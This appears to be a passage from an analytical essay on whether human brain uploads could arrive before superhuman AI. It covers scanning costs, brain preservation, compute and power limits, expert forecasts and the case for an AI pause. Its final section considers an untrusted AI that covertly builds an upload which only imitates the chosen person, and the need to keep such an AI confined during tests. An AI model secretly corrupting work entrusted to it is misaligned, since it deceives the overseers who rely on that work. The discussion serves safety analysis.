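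Sandberg points out that mass production would reduce this cost. If the price fell by 20% with every doubling of output, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. This seems optimistic, because it counts 19 doublings from the first unit, and manufacturers have already completed some of them. Imaging may also be faster than davidad assumed. A 2025 method called LICONN scanned 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. At that speed, about 90,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years.

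Electron microscopes are faster but much more expensive. The best have 91 beams and, allowing for downtime, record up to about 200 million voxels a second. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 19,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced instrument costs $0.5–10 million to buy and $1,000–5,000 an hour to run. Even at $1,000 an hour, the scan would cost about $1.7 trillion.

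X-rays could be much cheaper. They pass through several millimetres of tissue, so a computer can reconstruct a thick block from images taken at many angles, as a hospital CT scanner does. The best source is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that sends very bright X-rays to work stations called beamlines. Davidad would still expand the tissue first, because each voxel is about 300 nanometres wide. He assumes that further research will make scanning ten times faster, and calculates that 300 beamlines costing $3 billion could then finish the scan in ten years.

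| Method | Machines needed to scan one human brain in ten years | Cost of the machines | Ability to label proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 19,000 | $10–190 billion | Very little |
| Expansion and light microscopy | 600,000 | $120 billion | Many kinds |
| Expansion and synchrotron X-rays | 300 | $3 billion | Very few kinds |

The researcher Logan Collins estimates that X-rays could image a whole human brain in about one year of continuous scanning, while davidad's figures imply about 3,000 years for a single beamline. Davidad attributes about a factor of ten of this difference to Collins's coarser voxels of 75 nanometres, which might show the rough wiring but not the exact size of each synapse. He suspects the rest comes from Collins's assumption that several possible improvements will all work together. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian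 connectomics* (2024) says voxels must be no more than a few tens of nanometres wide to reconstruct fine fibres and synapses accurately, which supports davidad's caution.

SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, the scan would take a little over two years, but it would show only cells and long-distance fibres, and the collaboration has no plans to image individual synapses. Shrinking the voxels to 20 nanometres would mean recording over 3,000 times as many. Stronger X-rays would speed this up, but they also damage the tissue.

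X-rays also cannot distinguish many kinds of protein at once. Chemists have plenty of dyes that glow in different colours of visible light, but few kinds of atom are easy to tell apart under X-rays, and a beamline usually uses X-rays of a single wavelength. If an upload needs a separate measurement of each kind of receptor, a synchrotron scan would probably miss essential information.

Davidad suggests using expansion microscopy on small samples from every part of the brain to train software that predicts receptors from the shapes of cells and synapses. Researchers could then scan the whole brain with X-rays and use the software to infer its receptors. If the predictions are accurate enough, 300 beamlines would replace 600,000 microscopes. If they are only fairly accurate, the upload could have normal wiring but slightly wrong responses throughout, which is the kind of distortion Bostrom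 worries about.

The full plan would cost about $500 billion over 15 years, according to the discussion. With a first $1 billion, davidad would fund separate teams to improve protein labels, build a beamline for brain imaging and grow varied human organoids. Others would train software to predict activity from scans, design robotic factories for microscopes and finish emulating the roundworm. Starting with these projects is sensible because each team could find out relatively cheaply whether the expensive part is worth attempting.

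AI should help with some parts of this work sooner than others. Davidad thinks it has been speeding up image processing since 2017 and will help with modelling next. He expects it to take over manufacturing and repairing a huge number of microscopes last, since an AI able to do that would be close to superhuman. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project much, because it can't make chemical reactions in tissue go faster.

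### Keeping a brain until the scanner is ready

A ten-year scan requires tissue that won't decay for ten years, and the brains of people who die before scanners exist would have to be preserved for much longer. The leading preservation method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels, and it quickly locks proteins in place. They then gradually add an antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it becomes glassy without forming damaging ice crystals.

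Researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine demonstrated the method on rabbit and pig brains. It won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize for a small mammal in 2016 and for a large mammal in 2018, after judges examined electron microscope images and found that the connections between neurons were well preserved. This is good evidence that the wiring survives. But the judges looked at samples and did not trace a whole brain, and nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved brain. The fixative also kills the brain, so nobody can revive it.

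The pigs and rabbits were also under anaesthetic when the process began. In a person who has died naturally, clots and swelling may already have blocked small vessels, so the fixative might not reach every part of the brain. Starting just before death would avoid this, but the procedure might then legally count as killing.

Preservation also limits the choice of scanning method. Neurons have to be alive to make barcode proteins, so E11 Bio's method would not work on a brain that is already preserved. A living volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before dying. For everyone else, the project would depend on programs like PATHFINDER. Strong fixatives can also stop antibodies from reaching their targets, so researchers would need to check that they could still measure the receptors in a brain stored this way.

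### How much computing one upload needs

The computing needed to run an emulation depends mainly on how much biology the model includes. A simple model neuron, like those in Shiu's fly model, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. A model that tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane can take over 1,000. Dividing the neuron into separate branches multiplies that number, and simulating synapses adds more operations.

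Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the total for several levels of detail. The last column below assumes chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for a modern AI chip.

| Level of detail | Operations a second for one human brain | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
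| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The first three rows cover the range that most of the roadmap's workshop participants thought plausible, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten million. A common planning figure of 10^18 operations a second is the roadmap's estimate for the simplest of these models, and it may be far too low for an upload that has to learn and keep its character.

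Recent estimates for simple neurons fall on both sides of that figure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. But their longer technical review puts a neuron at 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, or 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 for a human brain. The gap matters less than it seems, because both documents identify memory and the links between chips as the real constraints. Schons estimates that a human-scale model of simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems, and that they would spend most of their time moving data.

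A team at Fudan University has already simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs. Depending on how often the neurons fired, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so five minutes of simulated activity could take about ten hours. It had perhaps a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain, and the team guessed its wiring from low-resolution brain scans. An earlier simulation of the cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 processors.

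These simulations show that computers can hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but not that anyone has the right data to fill it. *Press & Media*, a summary from MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the 2025 review, names data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### What limits the speed-up

The thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's arms-race example would mean running about 100,000 times faster than the Fudan simulation, with several times as many synapses.

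Memory is the first obstacle. A top AI chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory and could read about 8 terabytes a second. Suppose an upload fills 2 petabytes and the program has to read all of it for every simulated millisecond. At normal speed, each chip could then hold only 8 gigabytes of the upload, the amount it can read in a millisecond, so the upload would need 250,000 chips. Running it a thousand times faster would take 250 million.

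Better software could reduce this greatly. Many human neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so a program could update each synapse only when a signal reaches it. Chips that store data beside the circuits that use it would also help. Copies that could not learn might share one stored set of connections, though they would have the same handicap as davidad's uploads that cannot form new memories.

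Communication is harder to improve because the speed of light limits it. Suppose signals have one millisecond to cross the simulated brain at normal speed, which is strict because many signals in a biological brain take ten milliseconds or more. At a thousandfold speed-up, they would have one microsecond to cross the computer. Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in that time, so the whole machine would have to fit inside one building. Switches between chips add further delays, and a message in an ordinary data centre often takes a few microseconds. That would limit the speed-up to a few hundredfold unless engineers built a special network. If signals could take ten milliseconds, the limit with an ordinary network would be a few thousandfold. At a millionfold speed-up, even ten milliseconds would let a signal travel only two metres.

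The machine needs to be compact, which makes it harder to cool. If each GPU and its cooling use a kilowatt, Schons's 20,000 GPUs would use 20 megawatts, a million times the 20 watts a human brain uses. An upload running a thousand times faster on similar hardware would need 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors, all on one site. Each subjective year would take the same energy as at normal speed, but the upload would use it in a thousandth of the time.

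The ceiling of about five times human speed in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition therefore seems reasonable for machines like today's. Specialised hardware could go well beyond it, but the project would then have to develop a new kind of computer as well as a new kind of scanner.

### A few uploads

If simple model neurons turned out to be enough, a rich company or government could run a small team of uploads. Ten uploaded researchers running at five times human speed need as much computing as 50 at normal speed. They would need 50,000 chips and about 50 megawatts at 1,000 chips per upload, or a million chips and a gigawatt at Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips per upload. If the model had to include the electrical behaviour of every part of a neuron, one upload at normal speed would take about ten million chips and ten gigawatts.

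Scanning costs would also influence who was on the team. Uploading ten different people would require ten scans, each probably costing tens of billions of dollars, while copying a scan would cost almost nothing. Project leaders with a limited budget would therefore be tempted to scan one person and run ten copies. The team would then have no uploads of other people to restrain one that was bad or mistaken.

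### Eight billion uploads

At 10^18 operations a second each, running uploads of nearly everyone, about eight billion people, would take 8 × 10^27 operations a second at normal speed. That is 1.6 million times the computing needed for the 5,000 uploads that, by the same memo's estimate, the world's AI chips could run at the end of 2027. Computing capacity would have to double about 21 times to close that gap. A thousandfold speed-up would raise the requirement to 8 × 10^30 operations a second, which would take another ten doublings.

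Electricity use leads to a similar estimate of today's capacity. Data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 47 gigawatts. At 20 megawatts per upload, that would run about 2,400 uploads, with no power left for other computing.

| Power used by each upload at normal speed | Eight billion uploads at normal speed | Eight billion uploads at a thousandfold speed-up |
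|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts (20,000 GPUs) | 46,000 times the world's electricity | 46 million times |
| 1 megawatt (1,000 chips) | 2,300 times | 2.3 million times |
| 20 watts (as efficient as a brain) | 5% | 46 times |

The table compares each case with average world electricity production of about 3.5 terawatts. With hardware like today's, mass uploading is impossible at any useful speed. In the first row, even uploads at normal speed would need about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

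With hardware as efficient as a brain, mass uploading would need fairly little electricity at normal speed, but a thousandfold speed-up would take 46 times the world's current electricity production. A tenfold speed-up would take a little under half of current production and may be a more realistic aim, since it accounted for most of the fall in risk per subjective year in the earlier example. Uploaded people would also not need food, heating or transport. Humanity now uses about 2.5 kilowatts of energy per person for all purposes, which would be enough to run an upload on such hardware at roughly a hundredfold speed-up.

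Scanning everyone's brain could be as difficult as running the emulations. At $10 billion a brain, eight billion scans would cost about 700,000 years of the world's present economic output. The price would have to fall to about $14,000 per brain to bring the total down to one year's output. Finishing within 50 years would also mean scanning about 440,000 brains a day.

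## Surveys and forecasts: could uploads come before superhuman AI?

Every plan for putting uploads first requires either developing them before designed AI or stopping AI development long enough for them to catch up. Few people have forecast when emulation will arrive, and fewer have surveyed experts about it. There is even less polling on whether it would matter which came first.

### What the workshop polls show

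The informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, which favoured emulation as the safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), is poorly documented. Salamon's abstract gives neither the number of voters nor the wording of the question. An online commenter describes what may be the same workshop, held after one of the Singularity Summits, where every attendee wanted brain emulation to arrive before AGI. He thought they were mainly afraid of a hard take-off, a very sudden jump in AI ability, and not especially optimistic about emulation, but he had talked at length with only a few of them.

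If he was right, the polls mostly measured pessimism about designed AI. Someone who stopped expecting a hard take-off would have much less reason to prefer uploads, even if she had learned nothing new about uploads.

How these people were selected is a bigger problem than how few they were. If 20 people chosen at random from some profession all agreed, one could be fairly confident that at least 86% of the profession did too. But these people had chosen to attend, and many of them probably knew each other's views. They were also stating a hope rather than a forecast, and someone can hope that emulation comes first while giving it no chance.

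Larger surveys since then have asked only about feasibility. The largest told respondents to disregard the moral and social consequences of emulation, so it can't show whether neuroscientists would welcome the technology.

### Sandberg's timing model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the most explicit forecast. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity every time. In each scenario, an upload arrives as soon as three things are ready: affordable computers, a scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model.

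| Input | What the model assumes |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Probably the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, give or take a level |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | Past trends, extended along a curve that eventually flattens |
| Start of industrial-scale scanning research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
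| Time from then to a working scanner | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then to interpreting the scans | A much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

If emulation ever arrives, Sandberg's model gives a 50% chance that it comes before 2064. The middle half of the dates runs from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4% fall before 2040. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become good enough for emulation. Including those scenarios lowers the chance of an upload by 2064 to 40%, though Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate. He also leaves out the possibility that emulation is impossible for some deeper reason.

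The results depend heavily on the data for computing costs. An earlier version of the model, which used a different historical dataset, had a median of 2059, only five years sooner, but it gave a 10% chance of emulation before 2040, and computers never became good enough in 51% of its scenarios. Hanson objects in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that this version makes the cost of computing fall to a permanent floor, which it approaches by about 2040. His objection is reasonable, but removing the floor would mostly change the scenarios in which computers never become good enough, and it would not speed up the development of scanners.

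The assumption about when research starts has held up less well. Sandberg meant the shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, and no effort on the scale of a human brain seems to have begun by 2026. If every start date between 2014 and 2044 was equally likely at the outset, the average start date was 2029. Ruling out the first twelve years moves it to 2035. The median arrival date for emulation would move by less than six years, because computers arrive last in 56% of the scenarios. Neuroscience is last in 35% and scanning in 8%.

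Those percentages matter because, as Eckersley and Sandberg argued, uploads will start out slow and few if computing power is the last required technology to arrive. A million dollars would then buy enough computing power to run at most one emulation at human speed, and in some scenarios only a thousandth of that. Running a team of fast uploads would require cheaper computers.

Sandberg says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses. The model is useful for showing which of those guesses most affect the predictions.

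### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had submitted work to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from that of the biological original.

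| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers. The later dates are rough, because after 2095 respondents could choose only 2125, 2150, 2200 or "never". Even so, the typical neuroscientist's date for the first human emulation is about sixty years later than the date from Sandberg's model.

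Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied, and about a quarter of those who began did not finish. People with strong opinions about uploading may have been more likely to reply, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The respondents were experts on neuroscience, not on forecasting or building very large machines. It's also unclear how much help from AI they assumed, which could easily change an answer by decades.

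Respondents to the same survey estimated the probability that a preserved brain would contain enough information to emulate its owner. The median was 40% without recordings from that brain and 62% with recordings made beforehand. An easier question was whether anyone could in principle decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain. The median was 41%, but few answers were close to it, because they clustered around 10% and 75%. Expertise in memory, preservation or modelling made no significant difference to the answers, so the most knowledgeable respondents disagreed too.

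This split matters because the plan depends on copying a known, trustworthy person. If the sceptical cluster is right, better microscopes will never produce such a copy from a dead brain. Still, only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. Most of the disagreement is about what a scan must capture and how long the work will take.

### What doctors think of preserved brains

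A related survey covered preservation but not dates. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 through a website for verified doctors. The physicians had to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain was intact down to the synapses and key molecules. They gave a median probability of 25.5% that enough of the patient's memory and personality survived for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. Asked more generally whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 28% called it plausible and 47% implausible.

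Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* reports that the neurosurgeons' median estimate was 72%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that estimates were roughly consistent across specialties. The survey accepted at most 40 neurosurgeons, so a few enthusiasts could have raised their median a lot. The doctors' estimate also assumes that the preservation went well, which it often might not.

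The doctors' views on the law may be more useful to an emulation project than their probability estimates. 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation before cardiac arrest when a terminally ill patient had already chosen an assisted death and was unconscious, while 29% thought it should not. An upload project that relied on such donors would face divided opinion among doctors.

### The dates that enthusiasts give

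People who want to build uploads give much earlier dates. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* quotes Davidad in 2023 calling his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that "might work to get human uploads before 2040" with unlimited funding. Nobody has provided that funding. The dialogue allows 15 years for the plan, so a project that began today would finish in about 2041 if nothing went wrong. Davidad thought that membrane proteins would probably block the plan, and his confident forecast for the roundworm had already failed.

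Schons, writing in Asimov Press in January 2026, expects a human brain running on a computer "likely in the next few decades". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes his more exact forecasts of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and makes them conditional on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He also says human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the end of the century.

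| Forecast | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model (2014) | One human emulation at normal speed, if feasible | Even chance by 2064 |
| Neuroscientists (2024) | One human emulation, indistinguishable in behaviour | Even chance by about 2125 |
| Davidad (2023) | Human uploads, with unlimited funding | Possibly before 2040 |
| Schons (2026) | A first human emulation, probably not of one person | Late 2040s at best, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |

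The safety plan needs a faithful copy of a chosen person that can learn, stays sane and runs quickly, and none of the forecasts in the table describes this. According to the memo that quotes Schons, current timelines usually refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds and leave out lasting changes in the synapses. A useful upload would therefore come later than the forecast dates, perhaps much later.

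### Which would come first?

The next table shows what the two forecasts that give probabilities imply for different AI dates. Sandberg's column assumes that emulation is feasible.

| If AGI arrives in | Chance that emulation is already here (Sandberg's model) | The same, for the median neuroscientist |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Under 2.4% | Under 10% |
| 2046 | Between 2.4% and 25% | Under 10% |
| 2064 | 50% | Under 10% |
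| 2080 | 75% | A little over 10% |
| 2125 | Over 75% | 50% |

If the 2026 memo is right that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, there is only a remote chance that uploads will come first. By Sandberg's figures, uploads-first becomes a serious possibility if AGI takes until the 2050s. By the neuroscientists' figures, AGI would have to take until the next century.

Because the arrival date of AGI is uncertain, uploads have some chance of coming first. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, a 15% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2053, and a 5% chance of arriving later. Even if uploads were certain to come first in the last case, their total chance of coming first under Sandberg's model would be at most about 11%, and nearly half of that would come from the last case. The true figure would be lower, because the arrival dates of AGI and uploads are not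 independent. For example, if AGI is late because computers stopped improving, emulation will probably be late too.

According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to think the first AGI won't be an emulation. The article compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machine would flap its wings, when anyone with a mostly working mechanical bird could have turned it into an aeroplane. Hanson is a well-known exception, who still believed in 2024 that emulations would come before other forms of *cheap* AGI.

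Hanson's forecast is about cheap AI because he studies economies, and a machine changes the economy when it costs less than a worker. A single very expensive AI that could design weapons or take over computer networks would be dangerous long before AI became cheaper than workers. So even if Hanson is right about the labour market, uploads could arrive too late to help with safety. Someone who thinks that today's methods will stall and that AGI is many decades away has a better reason to keep uploads-first as an option, but less reason to hurry.

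### How long a pause would have to last

A halt to AI development could give emulation time to catch up. In a discussion of another brain-like approach to safe AI, one commenter expected the work to take 10 to 15 years and ordinary machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous in about five. He concluded that any such plan was incomplete without a way to gain the extra time. The same is true of uploading, where the gap is larger.

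A pause of a year or two would make almost no difference to whether uploads come first, since they are at best about 22 years away, but the longer halts that some people want could be enough. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes one such proposal, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty with no end date in which nations ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. To prepare for it, they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses to do the job that others have in mind for uploads.

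Their ban could also hinder uploading. On hardware like today's, one upload would need at least thousands of AI chips, and such a treaty would forbid installations of that kind. Governments could exempt brain emulation, but the exempt machines could also run AI, so inspectors would have to monitor what each one was doing.

The moratorium would also have to last. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 32% chance of lasting 22 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 10%, that falls to about 10%. The 2026 memo puts the chance that emulations are useful for safety and governments can sustain a moratorium at only 1%. This is a rough guess, the product of two guesses of 10%, and it conveys little more than that both conditions seem unlikely.

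Bostrom considers whether a long delay to superintelligence would benefit people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the risk of AI killing everyone is above 97%. If the launch can be delayed for safety research, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, because people keep dying in the meantime.

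On the same numbers, about 42% of people alive today would die during a 22-year pause for uploading, assuming 40 years of life expectancy and a constant death rate. Even if uploads then made AI perfectly safe, the wait would lengthen the average life only if the risk of launching AI now were above 41%. If uploads halved the risk instead, the threshold would be 58%. If emulation took 42 years, the threshold would be 63% even with perfect safety.

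These calculations also count against waiting 22 years for uploads because a shorter pause is possible. Delaying launch by a year or two could bring much of the same safety with a small fraction of the deaths. This is why Bostrom often favours pausing for only a few months or years once an AGI-capable system exists.

Several of Bostrom's assumptions could reasonably be changed in ways that favour a longer delay. People who place less value on extra centuries of life should accept longer delays. A medical breakthrough would also make waiting more acceptable. In one of Bostrom's examples, ageing slows by 90% within five years, and it might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the other 45 about a tenth of it, so the total risk would be lower than that of ten ordinary years.

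Brain preservation could also help justify a pause. If everyone who died during a 22-year pause were preserved well, and each had the 40% chance of recovery that the median neuroscientist gives, the pause would be worthwhile at a risk above about 24% instead of 41%. But only several hundred people have ever been preserved, so preserving everyone who dies is a long way from being policy.

Counting people who don't exist yet changes the results most. Extinction would prevent all future generations, while a delay of a few decades would prevent very few. Bostrom acknowledges that, from this impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for later work. Most of the case for uploads as protection against existential risk rests on future generations, so his results don't refute it. They do explain why it would be so hard to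 persuade people to live through a pause long enough to develop uploads. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### AI that speeds up neuroscience

A project could use AI to achieve uploads sooner instead of slowing AI down. Work since 2023 has changed the outlook for several of the tasks that davidad ranked by how soon AI could take them over.

| Task, from easiest to hardest to automate | Position by 2026 |
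|---|---|
| Turning images into a wiring diagram | AI does most of the tracing, and people correct far fewer errors than before |
| Modelling a brain's activity from its wiring | Models handle some fast responses, but the rules of learning are largely unknown |
| Microscopes that decide where to look | Faster optics exist, but their images are still too coarse to trace every fibre |
| Designing microscopes and preparing tissue | Mostly human work |
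| Planning and running a huge microscope factory | Human work, but the factory may be much smaller than davidad feared |

The last row is the most encouraging. Davidad's 600,000 microscopes would have needed to run for ten years, a total of 6 million microscope-years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that combining the best current tissue preparation with faster optics would cut this to about 16,000. A one-year scan would then need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, roughly the staff of one large factory. Nobody has yet combined the two methods at the necessary resolution. If somebody does, people could run the scan themselves, so the task that was hardest to automate would no longer need automation.

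That leaves modelling, the second row, which looks harder now than it did in davidad's ranking. He saw it as mainly a mathematical problem that machine learning would soon be able to solve. The memo distinguishes how a neuron responds over milliseconds, which is fairly well understood, from how its synapses change over hours and days. Those changes depend on chemistry that no one can watch in an intact brain at the necessary resolution, because the best imaging methods destroy the tissue. Better software can't make up for the missing data. A laboratory could collect data by growing neurons, stimulating them and taking them apart at set times. A million measurements would cost perhaps $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. It is unclear which number of measurements is closer to what an upload needs.

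In the 2023 dialogue, Sandberg proposed doing some of the testing without tissue. Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, rewrite it as a set of realistic neurons, fold those into a three-dimensional shape and generate fake scans of it. They would then try to recover the computation from the scans. AI could run thousands of these tests to check whether the scanning and modelling methods worked on a brain that obeyed the assumed rules, but the tests could not reveal a rule that the researchers had missed. Sandberg thought that noticing what was missing would require intelligence at or beyond the human level.

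If the late 2040s is right for today's pace, a project would have to average a little over twice that pace to finish within ten years, and over four times to finish within five. On the neuroscientists' median date, the figures are about ten and twenty times. A doubling seems achievable with AI tools, but the same tools would probably speed up AI research more, because it is mostly digital work, while emulation has to wait for tissue to soak and neurons to grow. If the tools doubled the speed of emulation research and tripled the speed of AI research, uploads would be 11 years away instead of 22, and an AGI that had been ten years away would arrive in a little over three. Uploads would then take about 3.3 times as long to arrive as AGI, up from 2.2 times.

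### Would an AI that could finish the job already be the danger?

The memo estimates how long uploading would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and did everything except the physical work. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature before experiments can start, and researchers would want at least two batches. Scanning a mouse and checking its emulation would take another two to four months, and scanning a human would take about as long. If everything worked on the first attempt, the whole process would take about six months. More than a year is more realistic, and a careful team might want to try a monkey before a person.

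This could make uploading possible within the short pause that Bostrom favours, but only because the AI already exists. Uploads would then come too late to influence how people built the first superhuman system. They could still work on its successor or advise on whether to deploy it, if the developers waited long enough.

Narrower tools avoid this problem. A program that traces neurons is no threat to anyone, and better tracing programs have already saved years of labour. But the remaining tasks are harder to do with narrow tools. A system that could work out the unknown rules of learning, notice what human scientists had overlooked and direct thousands of experiments would also be able to do most other science, including AI research. AI might become very good at neuroscience while staying weak elsewhere, but people planning for uploads can't count on that.

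Suppose a powerful AI completes the work on emulation, and its makers don't know whether they can trust it. The AI would have written much of the software that the upload runs on and chosen how to fill the gaps in the scan, so the upload could be a faithful copy of a trustworthy person or something that only talks like her. If the makers do trust the AI, they could ask it to help with alignment directly, which would be quicker and would not require anyone to die.

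Blind memory tests on mice, like the one Kaufman proposed for worms, would catch crude failures in the AI's work. They would be much less likely to catch a slight change in a person's values that appeared only after months, and a developer would have to keep the AI confined throughout the tests. A developer able to do that for a year could also spend the year studying the AI itself.
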